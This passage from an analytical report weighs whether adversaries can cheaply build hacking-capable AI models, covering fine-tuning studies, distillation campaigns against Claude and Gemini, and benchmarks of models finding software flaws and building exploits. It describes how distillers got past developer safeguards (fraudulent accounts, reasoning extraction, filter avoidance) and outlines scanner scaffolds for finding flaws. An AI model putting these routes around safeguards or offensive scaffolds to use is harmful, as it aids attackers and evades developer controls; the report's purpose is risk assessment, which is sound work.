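The study probably overstates what a typical criminal group could have done, since few have anything like OpenAI's training software or staff. But it may understate what a government could do, because the training sets were small and contained no real zero-days, and the scaffolds were simple. OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so it underestimated their worst case too.

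METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the method before OpenAI released the model (METR, 2025). It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones and had only partly met the sixth, a request for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close the fine-tuned model came. METR notes that its review did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result for anyone to use.

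### Results since 2025

The finding that fine-tuning barely improves hacking has not held up well. *CyberFactory* (August 2026) describes a specialist model built from Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. Yang, Li and colleagues tested the specialist on CyberGym, where a model receives a program and a description of a known flaw in it, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. With an hour per task, the original model succeeded 29.6 per cent of the time and the specialist 58.1 per cent. Two larger open-weight models, Kimi K2.7 and GLM-5.2, reached 51.7 and 43.3 per cent with the same tools and time limit.

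The two studies used different models and tests, so no single cause explains the contrast. The training material seems likely to be part of the reason. OpenAI had 264 competition puzzles, while Yang and colleagues used recorded flaws in real software, much like those in the test. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the same open-source programs. They also trained their specialist on successful attempts by GLM-5.2, a form of distillation, and it outperformed GLM-5.2. Reproducing a flaw that someone has already described is also easier than discovering one.

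Yang and colleagues used 256 chips. At the price per chip-hour that Outflank paid, those chips would cost about $17,000 a day. Even a month of training would cost about half a million dollars, which OpenAI's imagined adversary could have afforded.

Open-weight models have improved since OpenAI's study, and so have closed ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. A model that comes close to o3, OpenAI's yardstick in 2025, is therefore no longer necessarily close to the frontier. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed none of 41 exploit-writing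 tasks, while the best closed model completed 20. Anyone trying to train Kimi K3 on such tasks by trial and error would have few successes to reward.

Tse and colleagues argue that developers should treat worst-case fine-tuning as necessary before releasing any open-weight model, because ordinary tests of the released version show only the minimum it might do once others modify it. They also want developers to test other modifications, such as merging one model with another. Each test reflects only what is possible at the time, and OpenAI's researchers warned that even small open-weight models might reach "High" capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

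### When a specialist is worth building

Normann and colleagues trained the clearest example of a cheap specialist model. Its success rate within 20 rounds of commands rose from 40.8 per cent to 79.2 per cent after training on examples, and to 93.3 per cent after practice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time but cost about 83 times as much per success, at nearly 18 cents compared with a fifth of a cent. Training the specialist model cost $121, which pays for itself after about 700 successes.

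DeepSeek V4 Flash, the general open-weight model that had supplied the training examples, was a stronger competitor. It succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time at just under half a cent per success. The specialist saves only about a quarter of a cent per success by comparison, so it needs some 47,000 successes to recover its training cost. An adversary interested only in price and reliability would usually do better to run DeepSeek's model unchanged. The specialist's advantage is that it needs only about 8 gigabytes of memory and runs on a single consumer graphics card, while DeepSeek's weights take up about 160 gigabytes.

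The specialist was also much narrower than one would guess from its score. It succeeded every time on ten scenarios that resembled its training and on an eleventh that the untrained model could already solve. The twelfth involved a kind of weakness the researchers had deliberately left out of the training, and the specialist succeeded in two of ten attempts. Claude succeeded in all ten, as did Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model from Google that had received no special training. Normann and colleagues think success on the twelfth scenario depends strongly on what a model learned in pretraining.

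An adversary who needs many skills may therefore have to pay to teach the model each one separately. If each skill took as much expert time as Dante-7B, twenty skills would take five years of specialist labour and cost about $1 million, excluding computing. A state programme with a thousand skilled staff could divide that work among them. A large criminal group might manage one or two skills that it expected to use constantly. An individual could afford the computing used for Dante-7B, but three months of specialist time would far exceed the days or weeks that RAND expects someone in that tier to spend.

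## Distillation from frontier models

A builder who cannot spare three months of an expert's time may be able to get much of the same help from a stronger AI model. In distillation, a model called the student learns from the stronger model, called the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones for customers. The dispute is about companies that distil someone else's model without permission.

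### What the teacher supplies

The simplest method is to send the teacher model many questions and train the student on the answers. Someone who wanted a model to summarise contracts could collect 50,000 summaries from a frontier model in a few days, whereas a lawyer spending an hour on each would need about 25 years.

The student learns more if it also sees the teacher's reasoning. Most frontier models reason in writing before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of that reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) reports an experiment in which Anthropic trained students on its own Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair recorded bugs in real software, and a student trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the reasoning made the student fail about 1.4 times as often, but it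 still repaired most of the bugs.

A teacher model can also grade a student model's work while the student learns by practice. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic describes accounts it traced to DeepSeek that had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. This could cost a developer far less than hiring experts. If a grade takes 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, it costs three cents, compared with the $20 assumed earlier for an expert, and 24,000 grades cost $720. The saving matters most for work that no program can check, such as a written analysis. But the grades are only as good as the teacher's judgment, and the student may learn to get high grades without doing the task well.

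Training a model through practice also requires tasks, and a frontier model can write those too. Anthropic says distillers use Claude to produce tens of thousands of different tasks. In its worst-case study of hacking, OpenAI had only 264 puzzles to train on. A developer using a capable frontier model could have more, although each new task would still need a reliable way to tell success from failure.

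The student model learns the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of question its builder asked the teacher. It does not receive the teacher's weights or any knowledge that never appeared in an answer. It can still match or beat the teacher at some tasks, because the builder can discard the teacher's failures and give the student further practice, which is how Yang and colleagues' specialist could beat GLM-5.2.

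The teacher's safeguards are unlikely to carry over, according to Anthropic, and an adversary would not want them anyway.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once.

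DeepSeek's share was small, at just over 150,000 exchanges. It sought reasoning on many kinds of task, grades for use in reinforcement learning, and answers to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors. Moonshot AI's 3.4 million exchanges covered programming, data analysis, interpreting images and using software tools. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, mostly on programming and on coordinating several tools in one task. The companies were after skills they could sell, and Anthropic's list of their targets includes neither hacking nor biology.

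Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation of Claude while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer that wants to keep distillers away from a new model therefore needs checks in place on the day of release.

The counts then grew much larger. In June, Anthropic told American senators that operators linked to Alibaba had extracted more than 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, it put Alibaba's total for May to July at 151 million. The campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

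Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar attempts on Google's Gemini models and attributes them to private companies and researchers around the world. In one campaign, someone sent more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and limited what the sender obtained. During 2025 it saw no direct attacks on its models from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks, though those groups used Gemini for research and programming.

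Most of the known distillers are AI companies. But if a company distils a closed model and publishes the weights of the resulting model, a hacking unit can download them without dealing with the American developer.

### The price of the answers

Anthropic's February account does not say how long the answers were or what the accounts paid. Suppose that each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, and that output cost $15 per million tokens. The three campaigns then cost:

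**16.5 million × 2,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.5 million**

The table uses three cents per exchange for every company. The later counts come from Anthropic's September report, as given in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. They cover different lengths of time, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Estimated price of the answers |
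|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported February 2026 | 150,000 | $4,500 |
| Moonshot AI | reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | $100,000 |
| MiniMax | reported February 2026 | 13 million | $390,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April 2026 | 400,000 | $12,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | $4.5 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | 23 million | $690,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | $100,000 |
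| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | $360,000 |

These estimates exclude the cost of sending the questions and training the student, and the assumed length may be too short. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful revenue" by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' paid traffic. At 2,000 tokens each, the 190 million exchanges in the September report would total only 0.38 trillion tokens. The two figures cover different traffic, but they suggest that a typical exchange was longer. At 10,000 tokens each, the answers in the February campaigns would have cost $2.5 million. But the companies may have paid less than the list price by buying subscriptions in bulk.

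Even $2.5 million is within the $1 million to $10 million that RAND assigns to one operation by a smaller state or an organised criminal group. At three cents each, an individual with $10,000 could buy about 330,000 exchanges, more than twice the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The answers are therefore cheap, but the builder also needs continued access to the teacher model and people who can use the answers to train a good student model.

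### How much distillation explains

Anthropic also argued in February that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that this strengthens the case for export controls on chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing this, because it competes with the companies it accuses. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects the dispute with investors' question of how well Anthropic can defend its lead before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing distillers, which is some evidence that it takes the problem seriously but does not show how much the distillers gained.

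The accusation met scepticism online. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. At the time, Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against the three companies. The settlement makes Anthropic's complaint awkward, but it doesn't affect whether its counts are right.

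China's commerce ministry called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian points out that distillation is common throughout the industry and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". He objects to treating distillation as theft, which doesn't rule out that Alibaba distilled Anthropic's models.

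A joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) makes a stronger claim than Anthropic does. It names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development, "not merely a supplement". But its account of DeepSeek is careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that August and September. They may have contributed to later versions of V3, but not to the original R1.

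The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. If the missing cost is what DeepSeek paid for the answers, the correction may be small. At three cents each, the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic reported in February cost less than a thousandth of $5.6 million, although DeepSeek may have collected many more from other developers. If the missing cost is what American companies spent to create the distilled models, the correction would be huge, but DeepSeek did not have to pay that.

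Nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the distilled answers, which would settle the matter. Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.8 measured the value of seeing the full reasoning instead of a summary, but not how well the student would have done without Claude. Token counts don't help much either, because distillers use the answers late in training, when a small amount of good material can change a model's behaviour a great deal. On the assumptions above, the February campaigns yielded about 33 billion tokens, compared with the 18 trillion on which Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5.

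GLM-5.3, which Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in September 2026, shows how hard it is to separate the effects of distillation from those of a developer's own training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that Z.ai distilled the hacking skills of leading American models. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, identifies GLM-5.3 as the model Z.ai was developing at the time. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai instead attributes the skills to reinforcement learning in longer and more varied exercises, starting from the same base model as GLM-5.2. Interconnects' newsletter post *GLM-5.3* calls this plausible and says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at this kind of training.

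Both accounts could be true. A company can train a student model on a teacher model's answers until the student occasionally succeeds at a task, then improve it through practice. Distillation would then have saved Z.ai time without accounting for most of the final skill. That seems more likely than either extreme, since Z.ai's 3.4 million known exchanges with Claude are substantial but far fewer than Alibaba's.

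A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and gave the hacking skill of GLM-5.1 as an example. If a distilled model can surpass its teacher at some tasks, its developer must have contributed something beyond distillation, though the source of the capability hardly matters to an adversary.

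### Keeping distillers out

Distillation requires access to the teacher model until the copying is finished, so cutting off access in time stops it. But Claude's history shows that much depends on the kind of restriction. Anthropic's ban on sales in China did not stop Chinese companies from using Claude, and neither did exposing them in February. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February's account, and about 80 times as many in two weeks of July. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but millions of exchanges were still getting through.

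Withholding a model gives distillers far fewer outputs to train on. When only about 40 organisations could use Mythos Preview, an outsider would have needed one of their accounts, and millions of requests from a single approved customer would have been hard to miss. A public version gives distillers access again. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Fable 5, the public version of Mythos with safeguards, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that only one of the misuse cases it describes from December 2025 to August 2026 involved models of the Fable or Mythos class, and that this case was a distillation campaign.

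Anthropic has since made its models harder to copy while continuing to sell them. In October 2026 it announced that new protections for Claude's reasoning had cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. The protections limit who can retrieve the reasoning, block requests that try to extract it, and penalise accounts that keep trying. On 24 September, Anthropic also resumed charging for requests that its most accurate filters block, so failed attempts are no longer free. It says these filters wrongly block fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand.

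In the cost test, the protections raise d, the extra cost of getting past the restriction. If the same money now buys a distiller only a tenth to a hundredth as much reasoning, a collection that once cost $0.5 million would cost $5 million to $50 million. A criminal group with $10 million to spend could not afford the upper figure, but a major state programme or Alibaba could. The student would also lose less than these figures suggest if its builder settled for answers without the full reasoning, as Anthropic's experiment showed.

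Anthropic calls its results early evidence, and they cover only the copying it can observe on its own service. A distiller may instead buy records of other customers' conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct extraction. Anthropic also warns that distillers can move to a less protected rival, so each developer's protection is much more useful if the others have it too.

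The American government has so far mostly given warnings and advice. In their advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that developers detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with one another. Altered answers would make the student model worse without showing its builder why, but a developer that misjudged an account would give bad answers to an honest customer. Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation when Osmonbekov wrote in June. According to Martindale, China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

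None of this affects distillation from an open-weight teacher. Normann and colleagues took the examples for their $121 hacking specialist from DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download. A student can learn only what its open-weight teacher can do, so restricting frontier models still denies distillers the newest skills. But every open-weight release gives them a better teacher, and no one can revoke their access to it.

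### Skills the teacher refuses to show

Even when a distiller has access to a model, the developer can protect some skills by blocking answers that would display them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but completed none of the 41 exploit-writing tasks that AISI and CAISI set it. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so Claude's answers would give a student model many examples of good programming but very few exploits. The American models in that comparison ran with such filters off, so they displayed skills that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

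That explanation is reasonable, but Moonshot AI may simply not have trained Kimi K3 on such tasks. GLM-5.3 makes it harder to argue that blocking is enough. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, found that the model can build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Mythos Preview, only about five months earlier.

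If Z.ai did distil this ability, some of Claude's answers got past the blocks or it learned from other models instead. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that by mid-2026 the company had also collected billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Z.ai developed the ability through its own training, blocking Claude's answers could not have prevented it. Exploit writing is closely related to ordinary programming, and a program can check whether an exploit works, so a student model that has learned to program from permitted answers can learn much of the rest by practice.

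Blocking may still have slowed Z.ai down. According to company figures reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0. ExploitBench tests writing exploits, the skill developers try hardest to block, so one would expect this gap if blocking partly works. But writing exploits is also harder than triggering a known flaw, which CyberGym tests, so the gap might have appeared anyway.

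Distillation is harder for an adversary that wants only a hacking model than for a company such as MiniMax. MiniMax could ask Claude for ordinary programming help, which Anthropic sells to millions of people. The adversary has to ask for answers that the filters are designed to block, or collect permitted answers and train the dangerous skills on its own. A team with Z.ai's skill could try the second approach. It is much less promising for tasks that no program can check, such as laboratory work with a pathogen, because without the teacher model's answers there is no easy way to tell whether the student model's answers are right.

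## Specialists against the frontier in finding software flaws

A specialist model that an adversary can afford may still do the harmful task badly. Premise 2 is that it would do the task as well as a frontier model. The best evidence is on software flaws, because several security companies tried cheaper models on the same flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

### What Anthropic reported

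Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits for them. The oldest flaw it found was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to produce an exploit overnight and had a complete, working one in the morning. The model also found a serious flaw in a program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on shared computers, but it could not write a working exploit for that flaw.

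The scaffold was simple. The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed environment and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain flaws. Separate copies of the model then searched different files, starting with the highest-rated. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

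Anthropic also compared Mythos with its earlier models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.6 could often crash a program but never took control of one, while Mythos took full control of ten.

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos for any of this. They attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, a small model trained only on security work may lack the general abilities that made Mythos good at it. But there may be other ways to get the skill than the one Anthropic has described.

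Outsiders could check little of the report at the time because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports for Anthropic and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Anthropic sells the model and designed most of these tests, so independent results carry more weight. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found an improvement over previous frontier models, especially in simulated multi-step attacks.

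### Recognising a flaw

Someone attacking a large program has to search the code for parts worth reading, recognise a flaw in them, reject false alarms and build an exploit. A small model may be good at one of these tasks and useless at another.

Stanislav Fort is the founder of AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested only whether models could recognise a flaw when shown the relevant code. He took a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos had found in FreeBSD, another operating system, and cut out the one function that contained it, a short, named section of the program a few dozen lines long. He showed this function to eight small, cheap or open-weight models and told them which data came from outside. All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

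The OpenBSD flaw was much harder to recognise because it depends on how a computer handles very large numbers. Only gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model from OpenAI's worst-case study, explained it completely. Kimi K2 came close, but Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

A model's success on one flaw was a poor predictor of its success on the next. Fort also gave more than 25 models a beginner's exercise, a piece of harmless code that looks dangerous. gpt-oss-120b and many expensive closed models got it wrong, while the much smaller gpt-oss-20b got it right.

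### Rejecting false alarms

A model that calls every piece of code faulty would also have recognised the FreeBSD flaw. After Fort published his results, a reader named Chase Brower gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six of the models three times on each version. Every model found the flaw in the original code in every run. On the repaired code, only gpt-oss-120b answered correctly in all three runs. Qwen3 32B raised one false alarm and Codestral raised two, while gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 raised one in every run.

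False alarms matter more as the amount of code grows. Suppose 20 of the 35,000 files in an operating system contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 20 but also flags 5 per cent of the unflawed files will raise about 1,750 false alarms. If an expert needs an hour to dismiss each one, they will take up most of a working year. If the model flagged only 0.1 per cent of the unflawed files, there would be about 35 false alarms, which would take about a week.

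Software can check whether some kinds of suspected flaw are real. Many serious flaws let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and free tools reliably detect this while the program runs. Carlini and colleagues used such a tool with Opus 4.6, and all 112 of the flaws they reported to the makers of the Firefox browser were real. Any adversary can use the same tools, but its model still has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The tools don't help with flaws such as trusting the wrong certificate, which may cause no memory error.

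Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, concludes that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. This is partly because Mythos is good at writing exploits, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

### Searching a whole codebase

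Critics of Fort's experiment objected that he had shown the models where to look. Fort answered in *System Over Model* with a simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model describes the file, looks for flaws in it, and then re-examines its findings. It can search the rest of the code for a word or phrase, but it cannot run any code.

The scanner took ten hours to scan the core of FreeBSD, about 7.5 million lines of code in 35,000 files. Fort also scanned OpenBSD, and the whole weekend's work, including tests on known flaws, cost less than $100 in model use. Hundreds of suspected flaws in FreeBSD remained after the model checked its findings. Fort's team used coding assistants to help review the 30 to 40 highest-rated ones. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating a memory error that had been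 in the code for about 26 years.

The scaffold also reduced false alarms from small models. When Fort showed gpt-oss-20b the repaired FreeBSD function without the scaffold, it raised a false alarm every time. With the scaffold, which made it recheck its findings, it raised none in three runs, but it missed the real flaw in one run out of three.

The experiment shows that cheap models can find unknown flaws in important software without being told where they are, but not that they find as many as Mythos would. AISLE's full system had earlier found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful of them. Fort's main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, was also closed, although gpt-oss-120b did better on the known FreeBSD flaw. Fort's company sells a system that can use anyone's model, so it has a commercial interest in his conclusion that the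 system matters more than the model.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, found that models were much worse at finding flaws when given the whole file than when shown only the faulty function. Semgrep tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. With the whole file, each model made eight attempts at the FreeBSD flaw and eight at the OpenBSD flaw, and none of the 80 attempts gave a complete and correct account. Even when shown only the faulty function, DeepSeek R1 once described the OpenBSD flaw correctly but concluded that the code was safe. Semgrep argues that Fort's first experiment gave away too much of the answer.

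Vidoc Security, whose product finds and repairs flaws, had more success with two of the same models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. In its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first planned how to divide each file into pieces (42 for the FreeBSD file), and a separate copy of the model then examined each piece. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither fully identified the flaws in two other programs, FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

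Opus 4.6 appears in both experiments, so the difference between its results must come largely from how the companies used it.

| What Opus 4.6 received | OpenBSD flaw | FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file, one request (Semgrep) | missed in 8 of 8 | named the right function in 7 of 8, but only after a wrong first answer |
| Faulty function alone (Semgrep) | full explanation in 1 of 8, most of it in the other 7 | right function and part of the explanation in 8 of 8 |
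| File divided into pieces, one copy per piece (Vidoc) | found in 3 of 3 | found in 3 of 3 |

Dividing the file gives the model a short piece of code to examine, much as Fort did by hand. Vidoc's model divided the file without being told where the flaw was, so this was a fairer test than showing it only the faulty function. The companies also marked answers differently, as Semgrep required the right flaw as the main finding, with its causes, while Vidoc accepted an equivalent root cause. Vidoc didn't publish the number of false alarms from the other 41 pieces, so it is unclear how much work the method leaves for people.

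Both companies also started from the file they knew contained the flaw. Vidoc says scanning a file cost less than $30. At $30 each, the 35,000 files Fort scanned would cost about $1 million. An adversary with a strong but expensive model therefore needs that model to be good at choosing which files to scan, as Mythos did by rating them. An adversary with a very cheap model can scan every file, though it will miss more flaws.

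### Results on real projects

SecurityWeek reported that Mythos found 271 flaws in Firefox but only one in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Epoch AI, Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated Mythos on a par with elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The curl flaw was minor, and four other reports were false alarms. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

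curl was an unusually hard test. Specialists had audited it heavily, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. If those tools had removed nearly all the flaws, even a much better model would have found little. The result does suggest that cheaper tools had been good enough to clean up curl, which supports premise 2 for this stage.

The Firefox count is also hard to interpret because a weaker model might have found many flaws with as much spending behind it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for such work. Epoch AI counted serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations, and the May 2026 total was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. It could not say how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching.

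Anthropic gave early access to Mythos to XBOW, a company that sells automated attack tests of live websites, and XBOW compared it with other models. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reports that Mythos missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 on XBOW's test, and 55 per cent fewer when both models could read the site's source code. But Mythos was expensive. At equal estimated cost it was not the best model, and giving a cheaper model more time often worked better. This comparison covered only general frontier models, so it is stronger evidence about price than about specialists.

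Other models outperformed Mythos at finding some kinds of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested how well models find access-control mistakes that let one user reach another user's data. Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws, and 80 per cent of its reports were correct. The open-weight GLM-5.2 found about 23, 83 per cent of its reports were correct, and each run cost $4.29. Claude Opus 5, a general closed model, found about 55.

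The ranking is uncertain because Semgrep could run Mythos only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and it graded those answers by a different method. The scaffold also made a large difference, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finding 6.5 times as many flaws in its best scaffold as in its worst. Semgrep sells a scaffold, but it published the models' results separately from those of its own product.

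### Building an exploit

Mythos's lead is much clearer in building exploits. *ExploitBench* measures how far a model can get from a known flaw to a working exploit. It uses 41 past flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and several other browsers that runs code from web pages. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. Software then checks which of up to 16 steps the model has completed. The last step, full control, is making V8 run code of the attacker's choosing.

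V8's normal defences stay on during the test. They include a sandbox, a walled-off area of memory meant to contain the damage from a flaw. The table shows the number of cases, out of 41, in which each model reached each stage in the best of three attempts.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Full control | Average cost of an attempt |
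|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

The gap between the models is modest at the start and grows with each stage. An adversary could run GLM-5.1 about 30 times for the price of one attempt by Mythos. But GLM-5.1 usually stopped several stages short of full control, so more attempts would probably not have helped much.

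When the scaffold prompted the models to keep going, Mythos gained full control in 16 cases. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) count 21 different cases across the two sets of attempts. GPT-5.5 gained full control in one case when it worked inside OpenAI's own coding tool. Cheng and colleagues report that the only other successful model on the public scoreboard gained full control in two cases. They work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators verified the results.

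*ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether models could build exploits for 898 past flaws in a wider range of software. Mythos succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120, while no other model managed more than about 15. The testers had switched off several of the software's usual defences. GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Mythos here but fell far behind on ExploitBench, where the defences were on. The two tests also used different flaws, so the defences may not explain the whole difference.

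Anthropic's best-known figure also comes from a weakened target. Mythos turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* explains that each model made 250 attempts on 50 flaws and that Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox. Both models faced the same conditions, so the comparison still shows a very large improvement.

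XBOW, by contrast, judged Mythos less impressive at proving flaws exploitable than at finding them. XBOW's targets were live websites, where an attack may depend on settings and on how several programs fit together, and the code does not reveal all of this. On ExploitBench, Mythos had the code, the fix and a copy of the program to experiment on.

The cheap models Fort tested could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none suggested the method Mythos used to get around the main obstacle. Several suggested alternatives, which Fort did not test. He expected the gap with Mythos to narrow if the models could use tools. ExploitBench gave such tools to GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and a third open-weight model, and none got past the sandbox.

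Open-weight models have since improved. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but still never gained full control. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model made meaningful progress on the company's hardest exercises but completed none of them.

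The main evidence that targeted training works at this stage is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained on hacking exercises. It still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai started from a large general model that was already good at programming, so GLM-5.3's success does not show that a small model could learn the same skill.

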